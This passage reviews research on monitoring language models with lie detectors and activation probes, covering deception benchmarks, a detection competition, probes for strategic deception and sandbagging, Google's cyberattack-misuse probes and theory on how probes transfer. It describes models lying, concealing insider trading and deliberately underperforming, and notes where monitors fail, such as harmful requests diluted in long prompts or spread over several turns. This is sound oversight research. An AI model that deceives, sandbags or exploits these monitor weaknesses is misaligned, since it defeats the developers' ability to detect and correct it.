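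Other researchers avoid the question of intention by asking only whether the model believes its statement. Wang and colleagues argue that this definition of lying covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone, without knowing more than it does. They add that a developer can ignore flagged statements where lying was expected, as in fiction. But this definition also broadens the detector's task, and a high score on such lies does not show that the detector would detect scheming.

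The role-play objection concerns prompts that place the model in a story. Assistants rarely deceive by default, so testers often give them a deceptive character to play. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing such a character intends to mislead anybody. Cooney accepts that some of his prompted lies may be sincere within the role. He uses them mainly to compare detectors and relies on the trained organisms for stronger evidence about belief. This reduces the problem, but role-play that causes more errors in one detector than another could still change how they rank.

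Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can change what the model believes. The prompts that elicit sycophantic lies in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* could do this too. Liars' Bench and Anthropic ask the same question neutrally, but this establishes only what the model believes in the neutral conversation.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* gives partial evidence that fine-tuning a model to lie does not simply overwrite its knowledge. Its models learned to answer truthfully as "Assistant 1" and falsely as "Assistant 2", and they also lied about questions that were not in the training data. To lie reliably about new questions, a model has to use the correct answer somewhere. The quirky models provide more direct evidence. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, so the activations still contained the truth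 when the model gave Bob's answer. Neither result shows that the model regards its answer as false, and neither covers models that have only been persuaded by a prompt.

Smith and colleagues think labels based on written reasoning are sound for current models, which supports Cooney's approach. They expect those labels to become less reliable if later models' written reasoning stops reflecting their beliefs.

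### Aletheia's Quest

In all these studies, the researchers who built or chose the detectors also ran the tests. Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, separated the two roles. According to the organisers' announcement (Cadenza Labs, *Aletheia's Quest*, 2026), nine independent teams produced the datasets, and the final ranking would depend on average AUROC over datasets that no entrant had seen. The call for dataset builders (Cadenza Labs, *Red Team*) offered selected teams $10,000 each to create collections of lies told by the models themselves. The competition used Liars' Bench's definition of lying.

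EleutherAI, a research group that entered the competition, has described how it worked. Entrants received labelled development data and could submit a detector every 30 minutes. The organisers ran each detector on two hidden validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with three families of models between 27 and 120 billion parameters and several fine-tuned versions. Entrants saw their validation scores, so a team could adapt its method to these datasets through repeated submissions. EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. The organisers hid both the final test data and the scores on it.

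Averaged over the three model families, the validation AUROCs were:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' standard probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' probe with a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Organisers' "Did you lie?" probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, transcripts only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with access to the model's internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

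Because Iris was so easy for the judge, it was little use for comparing good methods. The probes were also more unstable than the averages show. On Iris, the follow-up probe scored 0.99 for Qwen and 0.48 for Nemotron.

EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes. They often did well on the development data but fell to chance, or reversed, on the hidden datasets. After the competition, the team tested five of its probes on a wider collection of deception datasets, and every probe had a statistically significant reversal on at least one dataset. The team's final entry used a single probe, and only for transcripts where the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

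Most of the entry's performance came from a small judge model that answered the user's question itself and compared its answer with the suspect's. EleutherAI investigated how this could work when the suspect only claims not to know the answer. The team collected 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and half of which it reliably got wrong, and attached the same denial to each. Three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which denials were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because language models tend to know the same things. Good scores on such data may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can identify what a particular model believes, and the judge's advantage should shrink when the suspect knows more than the judge.

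On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI among entries with access to the model's internals, with a validation score of about 0.97 against 0.945. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the final placements, so the 0.945 does not show how well its method worked on new datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that the final test used ten held-out datasets, and that the winner among entries with internal access relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their own detector, which needs no labelled lies, would have placed 16th of 30, behind a supervised probe.

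## Tests that imitate deployment

A developer who monitors a released model has to set the probe's threshold before seeing the traffic, most of which will be harmless. Some researchers imitate these conditions by assembling test data that resembles what users will send, fixing the threshold on separate data, and counting false alarms on ordinary conversations as well as missed cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind for deception in 2025. The more detailed tests evaluate probes that detect dangerous requests.

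### A threshold set on ordinary chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted a probe that detects an intention to deceive. They trained it on the same simple facts placed after either an honest or a deceptive instruction, a method Natarajan and colleagues later adopted. The probe did not read the last five tokens of each fact. For a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal, it read only "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

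"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in three settings, where the model lied while playing a role, concealed insider trading, or deliberately did badly on a test. The threshold was set so that the probe would flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception.

AUROC was 0.964 on role-play and above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. According to Cooney, the reported recall at the chat threshold was at least 96%. But that figure depends on the token-based threshold in the released code. When he set the threshold to flag 1% of whole answers, recall on role-play fell to 73.2%, a drop that AUROC alone would not show.

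Short answers could explain why the token-based threshold was the more lenient one, even though averaging over an answer usually smooths out extreme scores. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 chat answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other 20 have five tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.05% of all tokens, so they barely affect a threshold set at the 99th percentile of tokens. That threshold flags all 20 short answers, or 2% of answers. To flag only 1% of answers, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the probe then misses more lies. Cooney adds that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall varied greatly with small changes, such as the choice of layer.

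A 1% false-positive rate on one kind of chat also doesn't guarantee 1% on another. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that later tests found such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. If 5% of a service's traffic is fiction and the probe flags half of it, the overall rate is about 3.5%, even if the rate on everything else stays at 1%.

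### Retests of the same probe

The good results on sandbagging did not carry over to a smaller model. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 2 9B, AUROC was 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie. Probes trained on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations usually contained enough information to separate the replies.

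In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators used deception probes to look for models that were hiding their abilities. Probe scores were clearly elevated on one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many tests, but in tic-tac-toe they tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Other behaviours also triggered the probes, and the investigators found no clean way to correct for them. On another model, Oak, the scores did not rise when it sandbagged. The investigators discovered this in advance by prompting Oak to sandbag to varying degrees, and they stopped relying on the scores. A developer could run the same check before release without needing real cases of sandbagging.

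The role-play result depends on what the honest replies look like. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The honest replies came from the same models under an ordinary assistant prompt. This resembles many deception tests, in which the system prompt alone reveals the label. To remove that cue, the researchers placed both replies after the character's prompt and ran the probes again. These are the mean AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

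| Probe | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed honesty | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Probe trained on replies that share a prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The instructed-honesty probe fell below chance, while a probe trained on honest and dishonest replies that shared a system prompt hardly changed. This suggests that much of the first probe's success came from recognising the prompt. A company that gives its product a fixed persona would need a probe that doesn't rely on the prompt, since every reply would follow the same one.

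The second comparison is also flawed, because the model would not have written the true reply while playing the character. That reply is therefore less probable and disobeys the prompt, and a probe could react to either property. The researchers trained their own probe partly on examples where the system prompt demanded wrong answers, which separates truth from obedience. They also count a character's false statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. Flagging such statements might be useful to a developer worried about misinformation but not to one looking for scheming.

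### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes for a different purpose, to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Such cases are easy to invent, so they trained the probes on synthetic data. They tested them mostly on text from real settings.

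GPT-4o made up high- and low-stakes situations, then wrote user messages for each, varying the tone, length and language. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded ambiguous or uncertain cases and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The test data came from six existing datasets, only one of them synthetic, and included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers.

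The probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Their mean AUROC on the test datasets was above 0.91, comparable to that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Large prompted models, such as Llama-3.3-70B itself, did better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. A prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama had a lower AUROC than the probe but caught more high-stakes cases at that false-positive rate. But the probe needed about a millionth of the computation, because it reused activations the monitored model had already produced.

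McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose using the probe as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a language model. This worked well on their data, where every test dataset had been balanced to contain equal numbers of high- and low-stakes messages. But they define "uncertain" as close to the median score, which falls roughly where the two classes meet only if the data is balanced. If 1% of real messages are high-stakes, the median score is that of a typical low-stakes message, and the filter would send mostly such messages to the language model. The approach would still work, but the developer would have to choose a different range of scores to count as uncertain.

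Probes trained on synthetic data alone did well on new datasets, but adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved them. With more of these examples, the probes overtook the best prompted model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

Hand-written messages revealed some remaining faults. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people scored lower than the harmful part would have alone. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Human annotators agreed with its labels about as well as they agreed with one another, and sometimes better.

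### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation goes furthest in imitating real traffic. Its probes detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short single prompts, and tested them on nine datasets. Four contain harmless prompts:

- short ordinary requests, with the training data taken from one Google product and the test data from another;
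- security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
- conversations of several turns that discuss security but never become malicious;
- long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by attaching public code to users' coding requests.

Three of the attack datasets contain short requests written by security experts, similar requests inserted into long stretches of code, and conversations that start out harmless and become malicious over several turns. The other two contain attacks reworded to evade detection, and every detector missed some of these.

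To combine the nine results, the researchers compute a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The error is the share of prompts flagged on a harmless dataset and the share missed on an attack dataset. The stated weights are 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the most weight because attacks are rare. For each probe, the researchers choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data and keep it for the test. The validation data include long prompts and conversations of several turns, so the test is better at assessing the probe's design than at showing whether a threshold still works after an unexpected shift.

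A single weighted number can hide a serious failure. The researchers first used a weight of 1 for missed attacks. Under that weighting, one probe missed 92% of the long attacks but had an error of 0.94%, close to the best result of 0.87%. They later raised the weight because the selected thresholds were letting too many attacks through. The published errors don't quite match the new weights, however. For a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the stated weights give an error of 12.3%. The published figure is 6.18%, which corresponds to a weight of 2 for missed attacks. The separate error rates are therefore more informative:

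| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe, highest rolling average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
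| Linear, rolling average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token before averaging. Both this probe and the plain linear probe did reasonably well on short attacks but missed most long ones.

### Why length matters

Averaging token scores dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score +5 each, and harmless tokens score −1 each. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is +2, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Learned weights help only if nearly all the weight stays on the harmful tokens, however many harmless ones there are.

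Google's researchers avoided this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest window's score, which the rest of the prompt can't dilute. The probe missed only 3% of long attacks even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a prompt with 1,000 windows would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 windows would cause one 59% of the time. Two of the designs that used maximum scores flagged 44% and 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Both caught every long attack, so testing only on long attacks would have hidden their false alarms.

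Conversations of several turns pose a different problem, because the malicious purpose may emerge only from a combination of messages, none of which is alarming by itself. The probe that handled long prompts well still missed 26% of these attacks. The linear probe with a rolling average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. The published percentages for that harmless dataset are all multiples of 1/61, so it apparently contained 61 conversations, and one extra false alarm would raise the rate by 1.6 points.

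The tests also imitate real traffic only partly. The long prompts are short requests with code attached, and the multi-turn conversations are synthetic. A real conversation that grows to 900,000 tokens over several days may look quite different.

### What carries over to truth probes

Reply length should matter for truth probes too. Cooney's version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe averages its scores over the whole reply, excluding any written reasoning. In a 2,000-token report, a 20-token lie would make up only 1% of the tokens averaged. Scoring short passages separately would avoid this but would give each honest report more chances to cause a false alarm.

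Long conversations may also change the representation that a truth probe reads. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that truth representations can drift very far over a conversation. Von Klinski's team uses single questions in its own tests and leaves natural changes of persona in longer conversations to later work. Google's windows might not help, because they address dilution rather than a change in what the activations mean.

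Misuse differs from lying mainly in that it is often visible in the text. A security expert can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for an attack, and a language model can do much the same. This makes labels relatively easy to produce and gives developers a strong alternative to the probe. The same sentence, however, can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Cooney had a language model check the Llama 3.3 70B answers in one Liars' Bench dataset, where models answer questions under a hint of harmful intent. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. Some of these disagreements may have been the checker's mistakes, but an answer that looks false in such data could be correct.

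Success at detecting misuse is therefore only indirect evidence about lies. It shows that a linear probe can use little enough compute to run on every message and can work on real text after training on synthetic examples. It doesn't show that activations reveal anything a careful reader of the text would miss. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether access to activations has advantages beyond saving compute. Such an advantage would be the main reason to use a probe to detect lies.

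Realistic examples of deception are also harder to get than realistic cyberattack requests. Experts can write new cyberattack requests, but a probe trained on lies that a model was told to tell may detect only the instruction to lie. Kumar suggests using such probes to flag models that have been told to deceive, and adding another method to check whether the answer is false. That would help mainly against a user or company that instructs a model to deceive.

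The false alarm measurements in these tests transfer most directly. A developer can collect ordinary conversations, fiction and long documents and check how many a truth probe flags, without first finding a single lie. This requires the sample to be mostly honest, which is probably a reasonable assumption about the model for everyday requests, but still an assumption.

### What happens after release

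Google's researchers report that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their error rates come from the test datasets described above, not from live use.

Live error rates are hard to measure, even for the developer. Reviewers can read the flagged messages and count the false alarms, but missed cases are among the far more numerous messages the probe did not flag. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is an attack, reviewers who read 1,000 random unflagged messages have a 90% chance of finding no attacks. Reading more messages would not be enough to find lies, because reviewers would also need to know what the model believed.

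Developers therefore have to rely largely on the shifts they thought to include before release. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to choose probes for the kinds of deception they fear most, so the result depends on which threats they list. McKenzie and colleagues warn that choosing in advance what to monitor can leave blind spots. Because Google's researchers included long prompts in their tests, they found that a probe that missed 14% of short attacks missed 99% of long ones, which the short prompts alone had not shown.

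## Which tests predict performance on data nobody anticipated

No matter how many distribution shifts a developer tests before release, a probe may later be used under one that wasn't tested. Whether the earlier results help predict performance under that shift is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one, though much of the empirical evidence comes from classifiers other than truth probes.

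### A limit on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the target error of a classifier fitted on source data. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the classifier, such as a probe, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target examples it gets wrong. The divergence, d, compares the inputs of the two datasets. Two probes of the same type may disagree on a larger share of examples in one dataset than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single probe can achieve.

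To prove the limit, let h* be the probe that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the limit.

An invented version of the city statements shows what the terms measure. The source contains affirmative statements, the target contains negated ones, and half of each are true. The probe tracks whether the city is in the named country, so it classifies every source statement correctly and every target statement incorrectly.

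| What the activations contain | ½d | λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and association | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Association only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the activations contain both features, a truth probe and an association probe agree on every source statement but disagree on every target statement. This makes ½d as large as possible, while λ is zero because the truth probe classifies both datasets correctly. A developer could find the disagreement by running both probes on unlabelled target statements, but would not learn which probe was right.

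If the activations contain only association, the two datasets look identical, since half the statements in each match a city with its country. No probe works on both, so λ is 1, and a developer could not detect this from unlabelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues describe a small λ as the most relevant case for adapting a classifier to new data, but a developer cannot check whether λ is small without target labels, because λ includes an error rate on the target.

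The divergence can be estimated without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But the guarantee then includes the allowance for sampling error:

4√{[2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)]/m}

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each dataset, 1 − δ is the confidence level and v measures how flexible the probe is. For a linear probe on 4,096 numbers, v is 4,097. With 10,000 examples from each dataset and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 11, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million examples. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for calculating a probe's error.

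### Why fixed truth values don't help

A statement's truth value does not depend on which dataset it appears in, but fixed labels do not guarantee that a classifier fitted to the source will work on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which evenly spaced points on a line belong alternately to the source and the target. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point is labelled 1. No point changes its label, and a classifier that splits the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets. Yet a threshold that fits the source perfectly mislabels nearly every target point.

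They then prove that the problem affects every learning algorithm, not only simple ones. No algorithm with source labels and unlabelled target data can guarantee success if it assumes only that the labels are fixed and the inputs are similar, or only that the labels are fixed and some classifier works on both datasets. A common remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. This greatly improves the result on some tasks and greatly worsens it on others that the algorithm cannot distinguish from them.

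*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the argument in a general form. If two possible targets require different rules, no learner that sees only the source can guarantee a low error on both. Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator are two such rules. The 2026 work also mentions a more cautious approach, where an algorithm examines unlabelled target data and either returns a classifier with low error or rejects the data. A monitor that did this would pass unfamiliar conversations to a person or another detector instead of scoring them.

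### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary shifts may be kinder. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy on the source with their accuracy on shifted data. The shifts included a newly collected version of a standard photo dataset and satellite images from later years. After rescaling, the results lay close to a straight line:

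Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, classifiers with 90% and 95% accuracy on the source would have 78% and 87% on the target. Source accuracy then overstates performance but still identifies the better classifier. For the new photo dataset, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 classifiers, and for the satellite images it explained 98.4%. Changing the type of model, its settings or the amount of training data moved classifiers along the line but not away from it.

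The pattern did not hold as well under other shifts. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, classifiers with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on other images, but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

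Truth probes often resemble the tissue classifiers. In the test by Poulis and colleagues, probes from early and middle layers scored nearly perfectly on the source data, but their scores on negated statements were very different. When all the source scores are close to the maximum, they vary too little to predict performance on other data.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse, so that classifiers with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. Wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Both are likely in lie-detection data, because the labels are often uncertain and a probe fitted on a few hundred examples receives thousands of numbers from each.

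In tests on reward models, Clymer and colleagues found that higher in-distribution accuracy correlated almost perfectly with better generalisation among the GENIES methods that read a model's internal representations. The correlation did not hold when they included methods that adjust the model or its prompt, such as LoRA fine-tuning. In-distribution accuracy may therefore help to choose between similar methods even when it can't be used to compare different kinds.

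Fitting the line between source and target accuracy normally requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that on image datasets where accuracy followed a line, the rate at which pairs of classifiers agreed with each other followed a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer could estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled target data. On the study's tissue and wildlife datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so the lack of a line in agreement can warn a developer that the method won't work.

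The finding is empirical and may not carry over from image classifiers to truth probes. Several association probes would agree on negated statements and all be wrong. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the probes differ enough to be unlikely to share a mistake.

### More data and slightly worse transfer

More training data improved source and target accuracy together for Miller and colleagues' image classifiers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found that this does not always hold for lie detection. The researchers trained small neural networks as probes on transcripts from Liars' Bench in which a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They used four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000. They then tested the probes, without refitting, on up to three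 other kinds of lie from the benchmark.

AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the other kinds when the probe had the most data and could read all the layers in the study. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised AUROC on the kind used in training by about 0.06 on average when the probe could read hidden layers. On the other kinds, it lowered AUROC by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, depending on which layers the probe could read. AUROC on those kinds was steady up to about 560 transcripts, then declined.

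The loss is small compared with the gap between 0.99 and 0.67, and more data even helped Gemma on one kind of lie and Qwen on another. But a developer who chose the amount of data by in-distribution score would have used all 3,000 transcripts, which on average did worse on new kinds of lie than using fewer. The researchers suggest that extra examples fit the probe more closely to details of the training setting, such as traces of the instruction to lie.

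Giving the probe more information also helped in some cases and hurt in others. When models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with a hint of harmful intent, AUROC was highest for probes that read only the reply and a summary of its token probabilities, and adding hidden layers lowered it. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes that could read hidden layers were near chance on these lies, with AUROCs of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

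Using a probe with 25 times as many parameters improved AUROC slightly in both cases, by 0.023 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.030 on the others. A developer relying on an in-distribution test would therefore have made the right decision about probe size but the wrong one about the amount of data.

### Testing a test protocol

Whether a test protocol predicts later performance can itself be tested:

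1. Fit many probes, using different methods, layers and training data.
2. Score each probe by the protocol, for example leave-one-dataset-out, and rank them.
3. Freeze the probes and their thresholds.
4. Score them on a new dataset that nobody used to design or select them, and rank them again.
5. Compare the rankings, then repeat the comparison on many more new datasets.

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

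ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of probes and dᵢ is the difference between probe i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If four probes keep their order except that the top two swap places, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

The correlation does not measure how much performance is lost when a protocol picks the wrong probe. Testers can measure this loss by adding a simpler figure, the best probe's score on the new dataset minus the score of the probe that the protocol ranked first. Neither figure shows whether the chosen probe is good enough to use, because a protocol could rank a set of useless probes perfectly.

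The number of new datasets matters more than the number of probes, because testing a thousand probes on one new dataset gives a precise answer about that dataset only. Aletheia's Quest produced suitable data, with two validation datasets and ten hidden final ones. Comparing how all the entries ranked on the validation datasets with how they ranked on the final ones would test a protocol more fairly than most studies allow.

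### A trial on ProbeDrift's scores

The scores that Stacey and colleagues published for ProbeDrift, their suite of five training settings, are enough for a rough trial. The correlations below use their rounded averages on short answers and cover the 11 methods that involve training. They exclude answer probability because its score is the same in every setting. The setting furthest from the target, in which the probes train on a single summarisation dataset, stands in for the new dataset.

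| Setting used to rank the methods | Correlation with the furthest setting, Llama-3.1-8B | Same, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.63 | 0.34 |

In-distribution scores did not predict performance under distribution shift in either model. In Llama, three methods tied for first in-distribution with a Prediction-Rejection Ratio of 0.63. In the furthest out-of-distribution setting, they scored 0.32, 0.08 and −0.36. The 0.32 was the best result among all 11 methods, and the −0.36 was the worst.

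Leave-one-out looks useful for choosing a method in Llama but not in Gemma. HUQ-SATMD ranked first under leave-one-out in both models. In the furthest setting, it came second in Llama, scoring 0.25 against 0.32 for the best method, but third from last in Gemma, scoring 0.14 against 0.52.

Training on several datasets from a different task is the only setting with a clearly positive correlation in Llama and a moderate one in Gemma. Both this setting and the later one involve training on summaries and testing on questions, so the result is consistent with a test predicting best when its shift resembles the later one. This similarity also makes the result less useful for a shift that nobody anticipated.

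Eleven methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the Llama correlation of 0.59 would run from about 0 to 0.88. Leaving out one method moves the correlation to between 0.48 and 0.77, depending on which is dropped. Estimating a correlation of 0.6 to within 0.1 would take roughly 160 independent methods. These 11 are not independent, since six of them use closely related distance measures, and four of those six also use answer probability. Two more are versions of SAPLMA that differ only in which layer they use.

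The ranking is also uncertain because many scores are close together. Eight of the 11 Llama scores in the furthest setting lie between 0.13 and 0.25. For the best-studied probe, changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 0.05 in such averages, so repeating the experiment could easily reorder the middle of the table.

ProbeDrift isn't a blind trial either. It varies the training data and refits each method for every setting, so it shows whether a method that does well after one kind of training also does well after another. It does not test a single fitted probe on a new dataset. A high rank also means little here, since answer probability beat all 11 methods in the furthest setting.

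### Comparing the directions of two probes

The strongest reported predictor of transfer is a weighted similarity between probe directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares a probe w_A, fitted on the source, with a probe w_B, fitted on the target:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension alike, whereas this version gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary more. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and that the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests that they disagree. Their weighted similarity is 0.83, because they differ only in a dimension that hardly affects their scores.

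Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of data, weighted similarity explained at least 95%, while cosine similarity explained as little as 1%. This is good evidence that cosine similarity is a poor way to judge whether two datasets share a truth direction.

The similarity is much weaker as a forecast, because fitting w_B requires labelled target data, and a developer with those labels could measure the source probe's AUROC directly. The close fit is also less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. The target-trained probes had AUROCs above 0.95, so their scores were close substitutes for the labels. The similarity therefore nearly measures how well the source probe's scores correlate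 with the correct answers.

That correlation measures nearly the same thing as AUROC. If half the statements are true and the scores for each class follow normal distributions of equal width, a correlation of 0.45 with the labels corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a correlation of 0.71 to an AUROC of 0.92. Both points lie close to a straight line that starts at an AUROC of 0.5 when the correlation is zero. The researchers leave a theoretical account of the linear relationship to future work, but the similarity between the two measures probably explains much of it.

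The covariance matrix requires no labels, so a developer with unlabelled target data could use it to compare two probes fitted on different sources. If their scores were strongly correlated on the source data but not on the target data, at least one probe would probably be failing. Like checks of agreement between image classifiers, this comparison cannot detect a mistake that both models share.

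### Choosing components that might transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to predict which parts of a probe will transfer. They cite Kirch and colleagues for the observation that probes with strong in-distribution results are sometimes unreliable elsewhere. They fitted probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing data, then tested them on sandbagging and on two sets of replies about insider trading, the model's reports to its manager and its answers to a follow-up question.

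They first divided the source activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Then they built up a small set of components for each target. At every step, they added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, but they always fitted the probe's weights on the source. Between 8 and 15 components were enough on average:

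| Target | All activations | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The other insider-trading set is not very informative, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there. The middle column shows that the role-playing data contained enough information to fit a good probe for each target. Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose the components, so they treat these scores as an upper limit, not an estimate of performance on new data.

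They also tried to identify the useful components from the source data. Probes restricted to the components with the largest weights in the source probe transferred about as poorly as the ordinary probe. Choosing the components with the most variation failed on both targets in the table.

A language model did better. For each component, it read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. The resulting probe closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

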